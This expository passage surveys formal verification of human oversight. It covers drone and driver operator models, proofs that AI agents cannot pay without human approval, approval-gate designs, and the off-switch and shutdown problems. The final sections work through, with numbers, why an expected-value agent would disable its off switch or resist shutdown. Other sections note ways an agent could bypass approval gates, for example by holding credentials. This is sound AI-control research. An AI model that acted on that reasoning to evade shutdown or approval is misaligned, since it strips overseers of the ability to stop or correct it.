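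In their scenario, a drone photographs six places, called waypoints, along a network of roads. It mostly flies itself, but the operator examines the images and, at three of the waypoints, chooses the next road. The map has eight directions of approach around each waypoint and nine points along the roads, so the drone can be in 6 + 6 × 8 + 9 = 63 positions. Some of these lie in restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

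*Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a web page about a case study for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, includes the code for its model of the operator. When an image arrives, the operator's workload becomes low or high with equal probability, because other tasks may come in. The probability that the operator analyses the image successfully depends on this workload. After a set number of images, the model treats the operator as tired and multiplies that probability by a discount. If the analysis fails, the drone waits and takes another image.

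Suppose the probability of success is 0.9 at low workload and 0.8 at high workload, and the discount is 0.75. That discount is realistic for some tasks. In one study that Feng and colleagues cite, people watching for signals began to respond less after as little as three minutes, and their response rate eventually settled at 70 to 80 per cent of its initial level.

| Probability of success | Rested | Tired |
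|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| High workload | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.6375 |

A rested operator needs 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 images per waypoint on average, and a tired one needs 1/0.6375 ≈ 1.57. Each repeat takes 10 units of time in the model, so fatigue adds about 4 units per waypoint on average, compared with 60 units for each stage of flight.

The model represents the operator and the drone as separate Markov decision processes, then combines them. Each state of the combined process pairs a drone state with an operator state. An action that belongs to both processes can occur only when it is available in both. Both then change state together, and their probabilities multiply. For example, when the operator approves an image at waypoint 6, they pick one of three roads while the drone leaves the waypoint in one of eight directions, each with probability 1/8. If the operator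 picks the road through a restricted zone with probability 0.4, that road combined with any particular direction has probability 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05. An action that belongs to only one process, such as flying along a road, leaves the other process's state unchanged.

The drone still makes some choices itself, mainly which road to take where the operator doesn't decide. PRISM finds the choice in each state that gives the lowest expected time to visit the required waypoints. This is called synthesis, because the software produces a controller instead of checking an existing one. The resulting flight plan is guaranteed to have the lowest expected time of any plan in this model, with this operator. Expected time is an average, so a single mission may take much longer. PRISM can also compute the trade-off between mission time and visits to restricted zones, but no plan can guarantee that the drone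 stays out of those zones if the operator sometimes sends it there.

In the model, a failed analysis always leads to another photograph, so operator fatigue only causes delay. This part of the model is optimistic because it leaves out a more worrying failure of human control, in which a tired operator accepts a useless image and sends the drone on.

It is also hard to know how often an operator will pick each road. Feng and colleagues therefore made a second version, a game in which the operator may pick any road, including the worst one for the mission. The resulting plan's guarantee holds whichever roads the operator picks, an approach similar to the one Dalrymple and colleagues later recommended for modelling people. The guaranteed figure is usually worse because the plan must allow for the least helpful operator. The model still relies on assumed probabilities for the operator's success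 with images.

### A driver model from cognitive science

Other researchers start from a theory of how people think. ACT-R is a framework for simulating human cognition on a computer, including human limits such as fading memory and imperfect movement. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) simplifies an existing ACT-R model of a motorway driver so that a model checker can handle it. In each cycle, the simulated driver adjusts the steering and speed, checks where the other car is and decides whether to change lane. The probability of pulling out to overtake is e^(−αt), where t is the gap to the car ahead in seconds and α is a constant that researchers could estimate from traffic data. The model also adds random error to the driver's judgement of distance.

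In one case the driver is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15, so they would collide in five seconds if neither changed speed or lane. The checker calculated a crash probability of 0.489. Eiras and colleagues then added an assistant that can suggest changing lane, staying in lane or slowing down, and can make small corrections to the steering and acceleration. With the best possible policy for the assistant, the probability fell to 0.242.

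The model has a parameter for the probability that the driver ignores a suggestion. Suppose the assistant suggests slowing down, the driver complies with probability 0.8, and a driver who doesn't comply changes lane with probability 0.3. The car then slows with probability 0.8, changes lane with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and carries on as before with probability 0.14.

A crash probability of 0.489 is hard to believe, because drivers come up behind slower cars like this every day and far fewer than half of them crash. Eiras and colleagues leave validation against real data to future work, and until that is done, the figures describe only the simulated driver. The finding that the assistant roughly halves the risk might be more reliable than either figure, but it also needs to be checked against real data.

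### From the alert to the halt

Suppose an operator responds to an alert in time by ordering a drone to stop with probability 0.95. The radio link delivers the order with probability 0.999, and a proof shows that the software always halts the drone when the order arrives. If the proof's assumptions hold, all three steps succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.999 × 1, or about 94.9 per cent. Out of 10,000 alerts, the operator fails to order a stop in time after about 500, and the link loses 9 or 10 of the remaining 9,500 orders. The software causes none of these roughly 510 failures, so proving more about it cannot reduce their number.

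| Change | Success | Failures per 10,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.9% | 510 |
| perfect radio link | 95.0% | 500 |
| operator responds in time with probability 0.99 | 98.9% | 110 |

Multiplying is correct only if 0.999 is the link's reliability when operators send stop orders. If storms cause many of the alerts and also disturb the radio, that reliability will be lower than the link's yearly average.

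Shared causes matter even more if the deployer adds a second operator. If each operator independently misses 5 per cent of alerts, both will miss the same alert in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of cases, or 25 in 10,000. But if 2 per cent of alerts are displayed so unclearly that nobody would notice them, and each operator still misses 5 per cent overall, then each misses about 3.1 per cent of the other alerts, and both miss about 209 in 10,000. Fixing the display would then help far more than hiring a third operator, who would also miss the 200 unclear alerts.

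The designers could also make the drone land by itself when nobody responds. This might prevent harm in most of the 510 cases, and a proof could cover it. However, the change would improve safety without giving the operator any more control, because the drone would be following its own rule when it stopped.

The figure of 0.95 has to come from measurements of people, such as experiments on how long drivers take to resume control. It also depends on the system's design, because an operator who gets more warning is more likely to respond in time.

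### Warnings from a running system

Dong, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) try to provide that extra warning in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*. Their system predicts the near future while the machine is running and checks the prediction against a safety requirement, rather than trying to cover every possible future at design time.

The main example is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Blood sugar should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and whether it does depends on the patient's meals and body as well as on the machine. A neural network predicts blood sugar over the next 30 minutes from data on the last 30. The software runs the network 30 times with different connections randomly switched off, and uses the spread of the predictions to estimate a range of likely levels at each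 moment.

The monitor then measures how far this range is from the limit. Suppose the level is required to stay above 70 throughout, and the predicted range is 60 to 80 at one moment and 40 to 65 at a later one. The margins are −10 to +10 and then −30 to −5. Since the requirement has to hold at every moment, the monitor takes the lowest value at each end, which gives −30 to −5. Even in the best case, the level falls 5 below the limit. The controller acts on the worst case and stops the steady background supply of insulin if that is more than 20 below the limit.

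Dong and colleagues tested this on 30 simulated patients. For adults, the new monitor warned of a dangerous level 23.0 minutes ahead on average, compared with 1.2 minutes for a monitor that checks only the average prediction. A monitor that reacts to the worst end of a range will warn earlier, so its accuracy matters too. A combined accuracy score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.54 to 0.93 for adults but fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for adolescents. With the new controller, all three age groups spent more time in the safe range. Dangerous episodes became less frequent in every group, but the drop was statistically significant only for adults. A second test, on driving, also took place in a simulator.

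The paper proves that the monitor's margins correctly reflect whether the predicted range meets the requirement. Whether the patient's blood sugar stays within that range depends on how closely the patient resembles the simulated people in the training data.

### Where operator models come from and where they fail

Engineers can model a machine because they designed it. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain that modelling its operator is considerably harder because the psychology, neurology and social behaviour involved are difficult to formalise. They divide human models into descriptions in words, programs that simulate a person in particular scenarios, and formal models that support proofs about every case the model allows.

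Modellers use several sources. Rushby suggests training manuals and the advice of human-factors specialists. Feng and colleagues based their operator model, which they call "hypothetical", on general trends in published experiments. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals that would explain a person's behaviour. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, ran experiments to identify the strategies people use to check whether a drone is where it reports itself to be. Data about the people who will do the job are clearly better than general trends, but such data may not exist while engineers are still designing the system.

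Validating a model means comparing its predictions with behaviour that the modellers didn't use to build it. This is difficult when the model depends on hidden states such as workload, trust or boredom. Wang and Pinto report that researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of workload, and that different ways of measuring it often give conflicting results. They also cite evidence that people perform worse when they have too little to do. A model with only two levels of workload, like the one for the surveillance drone, can't represent an operator who performs best at a moderate level.

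Differences between operators are a further problem. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis of 53 studies which found that introverts do better than extraverts at visual detection. Age and experience matter too. Suppose half of a company's operators respond in time to 99 per cent of alerts and the other half to 91 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, but an operator from the weaker half misses 900 alerts in 10,000. Feng and colleagues hope for libraries of individual operator models, which software could use to compute a plan for whoever is on duty.

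People also change as they use a system, partly because of the system itself. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a driver who is watching a film as the car nears roadworks. The car prompts the driver to stop the film and check the road, and the driver looks up briefly and says, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may only have done as the car asked. A model fitted to spontaneous glances could easily be wrong about this one. Drivers' habits also change over many trips, and a software update can make their expectations of the car wrong. According to Feng, refitting existing models may be enough to keep them useful, but researchers should test them on new ways of interacting with drivers as well as on new drivers.

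Operator models are hardest to validate for rare events. If an operator responds to 300 test alerts without missing any, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Testing also makes alerts frequent, and someone who gets 300 alerts in a week may be far more watchful than someone who gets one a year.

Accidents may also require several mistakes at once. In 2023 a research drone in the United States climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, report that the pilot had not set what the drone should do if it crossed its virtual boundary, had left the throttle in the wrong position, had lost track of where the drone was heading, and then reacted too late. They argue that models of how people use and misuse small drones are unlikely to be complete or correct, because the field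 is so new.

Operator models can also contain programming mistakes. In the game version of the code on PRISM's page, the line for a tired operator with a high workload gives a good image whether the operator succeeds or fails, which looks like a mistake. A model checker's result would be correct for the code as written, but it would describe an operator who never fails when tired and overloaded.

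### What a rough model can still find

Rushby defends rough operator models as tools for "refutation rather than verification". A passed check is only as reliable as the whole operator model, but when a check fails, engineers can try the counterexample in a simulator with a real pilot. If the pilot has no trouble with it, the engineers have lost little time. Rushby adds that in hardware design, searching all of a simplified model generally finds more faults than testing part of the real thing. The same method could compare an instruction manual with the system it describes, or show what a pilot used to one aircraft would get wrong in another.

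*A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) models a convoy of vehicles whose cruise control keeps a larger gap when the driver is tired. To increase the gap, the vehicle slows down, which makes the journey longer and the driver more tired. The system then increases the gap again, and after a few rounds the driver's fatigue passes the acceptable limit. Shaikh and Krishnan didn't know exactly how driving time and terrain combine to cause fatigue, so they had the checker try several formulas. They did not validate their driver model, and describe it as a record of their assumptions about the driver.

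This fault depends on only two of those assumptions, that driving longer makes people more tired and that the vehicle slows down for a tired driver. Even without an accurate model of fatigue, it is clear that slowing down lengthens the journey and so tires the driver more. An accurate model would be necessary to show how long a journey has to be before the problem matters, or that a redesigned system keeps fatigue below the limit.

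*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes between using formal methods to provide guarantees and using them to help designers question their assumptions early on. Most operator models are currently good enough only for the second purpose.

Designs that pass such a check still need tests with people. Chambers and colleagues start by simulating large numbers of operator mistakes, which is cheap and puts nobody in danger. They then run a selection of these tests with real people operating simulated drones. If a test passes, they repeat it in the field, where operators also have to cope with safety worries and sun glare.

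## Proofs that an AI agent waits for human approval

Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's invoices and must wait for a person's permission before each payment. Proving that it waits looks harder than proving that a drone obeys a stop order, because the agent's decisions come from a large language model rather than from a readable list of beliefs and plans.

Researchers have therefore focused their proofs on the ordinary software around the model. A language model only produces text. Before any money moves, a program called an agent framework has to read that text, recognise a payment request and send it to the bank. If the framework provably blocks every payment that lacks human approval, the proof doesn't need to cover how the model makes its decisions.

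### A model that may propose anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) develops this idea in full. The framework limits the model to a fixed set of actions, and the proof assumes that the model may choose any of them at any moment, with any parameters. The proof must hold for every possible sequence of choices, so it covers a highly capable model, a confused one and one that is following an attacker's instructions.

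Take a menu with two items, `read(file)` and `pay(p)`, where p is one exact payment with its amount and account. The framework keeps a list of approved payments, and only a person can add to it. The policy is:

`if the framework makes payment p, then p is on the approved list`

When the model proposes `pay(p)`, the framework checks whether p is on the list. It pays if p is there and does nothing otherwise, so the policy holds either way. The policy also holds when the model reads a file, because that makes no payment. These three cases cover everything the model can do, however capable it is.

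Real frameworks are more complicated, so Moon and Varshney's theorem uses two descriptions of the program. The abstract model is a simple account of what may happen. The concrete model follows the program's own steps. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. In the abstract model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever the AI proposes.
2. The concrete model refines the abstract one. This means that the two start in matching states, and that for every step the concrete model takes, the abstract model can take a matching step in response to the same action, after which their states match again. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the concrete step must satisfy the corresponding policy.

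Together, the two assumptions imply that every step of the concrete model satisfies the policy, whatever the AI proposes. The proof follows any run of the concrete model from the start and builds the matching abstract run one step at a time. The first assumption guarantees that every abstract step is safe, and the last part of the second implies that the concrete run is safe too. This argument is short, and most of the work is in proving the two assumptions for a particular program. Moon and Varshney do this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

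The method was applied to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with four kinds of action. The proofs show that the agent reads files only inside its assigned folder, calls only tools on a permitted list and stops after a set number of steps. None of these rules involves a person. An approval rule would have the same form, but the formal model would also have to include the person's input.

### From the verified model to the running program

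The theorem is about the concrete model, which is still a mathematical description. The program that runs is in Python. Dafny's compiler produces it from the verified source, and Moon and Varshney trust the compiler to do so correctly. They also trust a small piece of unverified code that turns the language model's output into items on the menu. They tested the compiled program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a proof.

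The concrete model also leaves out timing, hardware faults and simultaneous events. If two copies of the same payment request arrive together, the system might check the list and find the approval for both before marking it as used, and the firm would pay twice. The model can't represent this error because it handles one action at a time.

A more basic assumption is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified menu, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Proofs that an agent can't tamper with its stop mechanism depend on the same kind of assumption. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, software that restricts what a program can reach on its computer. Engineers test and audit sandboxes but generally don't prove them correct, so the evidence for this assumption is weaker than a proof.

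The guarantee also depends on how narrow the menu of actions is. If one item lets the agent run any command on the computer, proving that the agent stays within the menu rules out almost nothing. The policy can refer only to actions, their details and the framework's recorded state. It can require the agent to pay only what a person has approved, but it can't require the agent to pay only honest invoices, because the framework doesn't record whether an invoice is honest.

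### Finding a path without a person

Many deployers build agents as workflows, in which the developer fixes the possible steps and the order they can come in. A workflow is a graph, so a program can check whether every route to a payment includes an approval step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this by deleting the human steps from the graph and searching from the start. If the search still reaches the payment, some route to it has no human step, and the tool prints that route.

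For example, a workflow might read invoices, send those over £500 to a finance officer for approval and pay the rest directly. When the officer's step is deleted, the search still reaches the payment through the branch for smaller invoices. The deployer may have intended this, in which case the rule should cover only payments over £500.

Xavier and colleagues built 18 workflows to test their tool, and 10 of them had no human step. They deliberately included typical mistakes, so the figure does not measure how often real deployers leave people out. The tool checked an artificial graph of 5,000 steps in about 105 milliseconds, although the 18 workflows had only 5 to 12 steps each. The tool's weak point is recognising human steps. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks it supports, it looks for the word "human" in the step's name, so it would miss a step called "manager sign-off". Xavier and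 colleagues suggest more reliable methods, such as having developers label these steps explicitly.

The tool also checks rules about the order of events, and one of the example rules shows how easily a specification can go wrong. Its purpose is to require approval before new software goes live, and it reads:

`deploy → F approve`

F means "now or later", so this rule requires an approval at or after the time of deployment. Software that went live on Monday and was approved on Tuesday would satisfy it. A better version is `¬deploy W approve`, where W means "until, or for ever if that never happens". This forbids any deployment before the first approval, but it allows that one approval to cover every later deployment, including software that nobody has looked at. A good specification has to tie each approval to what the person approved.

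### What makes an approval count

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what that tie should consist of. In its running example, an AI agent proposes a change to a firm's software, and a reviewer must approve the change before it becomes part of the main version. The same design works for a payment.

Suppose the agent's plan includes paying a printer £4,800. A component called the transaction manager first fixes which version of the firm's payment policy applies and which past decisions the system may consider. The agent can't change either afterwards. A validator confirms that every route through the plan to the payment has the right kind of approval step. The system then assembles the evidence the policy requires, such as the invoice, the original order and the printer's bank details, and shows it to a finance officer. It stores this evidence with a fingerprint,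 a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.

The officer can approve, reject or edit. Here the officer notices a charge for a delivery that never came and reduces the payment to £4,500. The system records the fingerprints of the original request, the edit and the result in a ledger, to which it can add entries but whose existing entries it can't change. Finally, the request reaches the adapter, the only component that holds the password for the bank. The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

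| Condition | Example of what would block the payment |
|---|---|
| The route taken includes the required approval | An approval exists, but for a different branch of the plan |
| The decision used the fixed policy and ledger | The officer decided under last month's policy |
| The payment matches the approved content | The request still says £4,800 |
| Any reused or automatic approval is valid | The system reuses an old approval from someone who no longer has authority |

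If the bank's system fails halfway, the adapter tries again with a key derived from the approval record, so the bank can recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice. This works only if the bank handles the key correctly.

The design depends on the agent having no access to the bank password. Before AI agents, the person who approved a software change usually also held the login needed to make it. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the request on another screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues list ways to keep the password with the adapter, but they leave open whether a particular deployer does so. Their account of popular coding agents suggests that many setups don't yet meet this condition.

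Unlike Moon and Varshney, they have also not produced a machine-checked proof that their design is correct. They tested the validator on 999 artificial plans, and it accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about software changes, translations and writing suggestions. The stored content matched its fingerprint in all 252,386 cases where the data included that content. No live system took part, so these results show that the records are feasible, but not how the design would perform in a working firm. The two papers complement each other, because this design carefully specifies the approval step that Moon and Varshney's proof does not include.

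The record should also include the source of each decision. In the translation data, a rule that let short, supposedly low-risk translations skip review removed about 8.2 per cent of all reviews. In roughly 63 per cent of those cases, the recorded human decision differed from the automatic one, usually because someone had edited the text. Because the ledger included the source of each decision, these disagreements could be traced to that single rule.

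### What the person sees and who presses the button

An approval record is worth little if the screen described the action wrongly. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes that software compute the description from the action's actual details, such as the recipient and the amount, and never from text that the language model wrote. The description must appear in a part of the screen that a web page can't alter, and a person must approve it before any irreversible action goes ahead.

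The service that receives the approval, such as the bank, must also be able to tell that it came from a person. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) states this as two properties: the service accepts an honest person's approval, and it never accepts an approval that the person did not give. The paper proves that no protocol has both properties if the person can reach the service only through a computer that the agent controls. Everything the service receives has passed through that computer, so the service cannot tell from the messages whether the person or the agent produced them.

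A solution therefore needs a trustworthy device outside the agent's control, such as a separate phone. The device must also be able to prove to the service that it created the secret key with which it signs approvals. Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype using ordinary phones and hardware wallets (small devices that store the keys to digital money). The person approves with a button press or a fingerprint, and the guarantee assumes that an agent can't physically press the button. A stronger version also covers people who try to hand approval over to their agent.

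Approval steps are one part of authorisation, which is deciding what an agent may do and on whose behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and recommends deciding at each use of a tool, instead of giving the agent broad permission at the start. Every important action should be traceable to a person and stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to contest it afterwards. Enforcing these decisions reliably while the agent runs remains largely unsolved, as does limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. For example, ten payments of £490 each stay below a £500 approval limit but total £4,900.

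### Checking the log against the world

The designs described so far try to stop an unapproved action before it happens. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, adds a check afterwards. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do, and Metere argues that software should treat them as untrusted until someone has verified them. To take an irreversible action, the agent must first request it. A component called the broker approves or denies the request, and the system carries out the action if it is approved. A log links the records of these steps.

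Let D be the collection of changes that actually happened, and S the collection of actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. The criterion is D = S, comparing the type of operation and its target and counting repeats. Every change must have a matching record, and every record a matching change. For the payment to the printer, it works like this:

| What happened | Change in the world (D) | Record in the log (S) | Result |
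|---|---|---|---|
| Approved payment arrives | paid printer | paid printer | pass |
| Payment without approval | paid printer | none | fail |
| Log lists a payment that never happened | none | paid printer | fail |
| Money goes to the wrong firm | paid someone else | paid printer | fail |
| Printer receives ten times the approved amount | paid printer | paid printer | pass |

The last row shows a serious gap for payments, which Metere acknowledges. The criterion compares targets but not contents, so it must be combined with a check like the third condition in Guarded Commits. The criterion also misses an agent that only reads confidential data and passes it on, because nothing in D changes.

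In 27,000 simulated runs, four-fifths of them with a planted fault, the criterion flagged every faulty run and no sound one. The planted faults were the four kinds that the criterion detects by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the software makes the comparison correctly.

An action can be approved without a person approving it. For an unverified skill, the broker decides on every irreversible action, and the deployer can set it up to ask a person each time. Once a trusted reviewer has vouched for a skill, the broker automatically approves the actions on the skill's declared list. The log still contains a request and a decision, and D can equal S even if nobody saw the request. To find out whether a person was involved, an auditor has to check which broker made the decision, which the log also records. Metere's highest level of trust would require a machine-checked proof that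 a skill stays within its declared list, but Metere calls this level "aspirational".

### What researchers have verified so far

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. The verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a realistic programming task may take hundreds. Checks on workflow graphs scale much further, and the survey cites Agentproof's figure of 5,000 steps. But those checks need the whole workflow in advance, and most deployed agents plan as they go. Moon and Varshney's method doesn't need the workflow in advance, because it covers any sequence of actions from the menu. The survey's main search ended in May 2026, and their proof is not among the 38 studies.

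Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "Very Low", meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The rating applies to measurements, such as how often a method prevents harm. Repeating a correct proof doesn't make it more correct, although its assumptions may need extensive testing.

One of these poorly supported findings comes from a study of customer-service tasks, in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they tended to try another unsafe action instead of finding a safe one. The study used two fairly small models, so stronger ones may do better. Still, an agent proven never to pay without approval might also never get a legitimate invoice paid, and its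 deployer would then be tempted to loosen the rule.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying a program like PocketFlow was that specialists had to write the proofs by hand. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification, the models of the program and the proofs. Each of four runs on two small agents used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (word fragments), which probably costs far less than a specialist's time. Dafny then checked each route through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. At that price, a deployer could repeat the proof after every software update.

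Dafny checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, but the specification has no such safeguard. Moon and Varshney therefore put each specification through three tests before attempting the final proof. The file had to be well formed, a version with the substance of the proof removed had to fail, and a version with a deliberate mistake had to fail. One specification passed all three and was still empty. Its template had no field for the agent's sensitive actions, so the AI left the nearest field blank, and the rule about that field held because the field never contained anything. A drone model in which the operator never presses the stop button has the same fault.

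This happened when the AI could see the program's code while writing the safety property. When it couldn't, it had to express the agent's actions in the template's terms, and the rule had content. Moon and Varshney suggest also testing that each rule applies to something that can occur. That test would catch this kind of mistake, but not the rule that requires approval after deployment, because deployments do occur and the rule does constrain them. It constrains them in the wrong way, and only someone who knows what the deployer wanted would notice.

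Dantas and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of planning problems, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations of requirements into formal statements were well formed, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is old, and current models may do much better. But a proof checker accepts a precise statement of the wrong requirement as readily as one of the right requirement, so the remaining mistakes would be no easier to spot.

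Two accounts of working with AI provers place human review at about the same point, the formal statements to be proved. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person first reviews and approves the formal description of the algorithm and the statement of what it must do. The AI then builds the proof under supervision, and an audit looks for unjustified assumptions. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics research into the proof language Lean, reports that an agent can work overnight without help but sometimes assumes an intermediate step that it should have proved. It also reports that its main open question is how far people should check the translated statements.

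This checking should be manageable for an approval step, because the rule that a finance director has to understand could fit on a page, even though the proof may be long and hard to read. The director would need to decide which payments require approval, who may give it, what evidence they must see and how long an approval lasts. AI can draft the answers and point out cases that the director has missed. No proof can settle whether £500 is a sensible limit, because that depends on how much risk the firm wants to take.

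### Asked, but not necessarily understood

A firm can meet all of these conditions and still pay the same bill twice. Suppose the menu is narrow, the agent can't reach the bank password, the officer approves on a separate phone, and the log matches the bank statement. The printer's invoice for £4,500 duplicates one that the firm paid last week under a different number. The officer sees the invoice, the order and the bank details, all of them accurate, and approves the payment after two seconds.

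The proof is correct because it covers only whether the system asked for approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a valid record doesn't establish that the reviewer made the right decision. Their ledger preserves what the officer had on the screen, which will help an investigator later, but it can't show what the officer read or would have decided if the evidence had been laid out differently. Metere also warns that people who must approve every irreversible action start to approve without looking.

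Designers could improve control a little by adding last month's payments to the required evidence or by keeping the approve button inactive for thirty seconds, and they could prove that the system does both. The officer may still ignore the evidence during those thirty seconds. Aguirre lists comprehensibility among the requirements of meaningful control, but a proof about the software cannot show that the officer understands the evidence, because the software has no variable for the officer's understanding.

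## Theorems about AI systems that accept shutdown, and about what cannot be decided

An approval gate blocks an unapproved payment whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Other researchers study whether designers could build an agent with no reason to bypass the gate. Their theorems mostly concern agents that always choose the action with the highest expected value, by some measure. Such an agent can resist shutdown without any survival instinct. If its goal is to fetch coffee, being switched off on the way would make it fail, so disabling its off switch makes success more likely.

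### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what the human values but is uncertain what that is.

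Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| switch itself off | | 0 |
| wait for a human who never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

Waiting is best because the human prevents the loss in the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

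The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about the action's value. If the switch shut the robot down at random in a tenth of cases, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The robot must also be uncertain about the action's value. If it were sure that the action was worth +10, waiting for a perfect human's decision would add nothing, and any chance of a mistaken shutdown would make waiting worse than acting.

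If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 20 × ε = 9 − 11ε. This exceeds 7, the value of acting without asking, only if ε is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the human errs 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5.7, so a robot that acts in the human's interest will not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

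The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than 2 per cent of the time. A robot that gets better at judging what people want therefore has less reason to defer to them, unless they also get better at judging its proposals.

The two kinds of human error also have different effects. If the human stops good actions at rate w and allows bad ones at rate m, waiting is worth 9 − 9w − 2m. For someone who approves everything, w = 0 and m = 1, so waiting is worth 7, the same as acting at once. The robot has no reason to disable this person's switch, but the switch doesn't protect anyone either. In this example, the robot can gain by disabling the switch only if the human sometimes stops good actions.

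Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this too, with a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is:

`Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)`

Here π′ is how quickly the human's probability of approval rises with the action's value, E is the average, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

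Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. The game also leaves out other ways of learning what the human values, which a robot might use after disabling the switch and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys their literal instructions.

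In all these versions, the robot defers to the human only as long as the human's judgement is useful to it. This is an awkward basis for human control, because people want a stop button to work even when the machine calculates that they are wrong to press it.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out this stricter requirement in *Corrigibility* (2015), and Nayebi restates it as five conditions in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The agent must shut down when asked. It must not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and it must not press the button itself or cause others to. Any agents it creates must also accept shutdown. Otherwise, the agent must pursue its ordinary goal.

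Soares and colleagues tried to meet these conditions by adjusting the agent's goal to make it indifferent to shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares's group found was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown or to keep the switch working.

A theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024 helps explain why it is hard to do better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates it. Suppose someone will press an agent's shutdown button with probability 0.5 unless the agent interferes, and the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent.

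| Value of shutdown to the agent | Prevent | Leave alone | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 |

The agent prevents shutdown if it prefers to keep running and causes shutdown if it prefers to stop. It lacks a reason to interfere only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, which is difficult to arrange and easy to upset. Thornley proves this from six assumptions. Most are standard conditions on rational choice, such as that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most important assumption for human control is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered.

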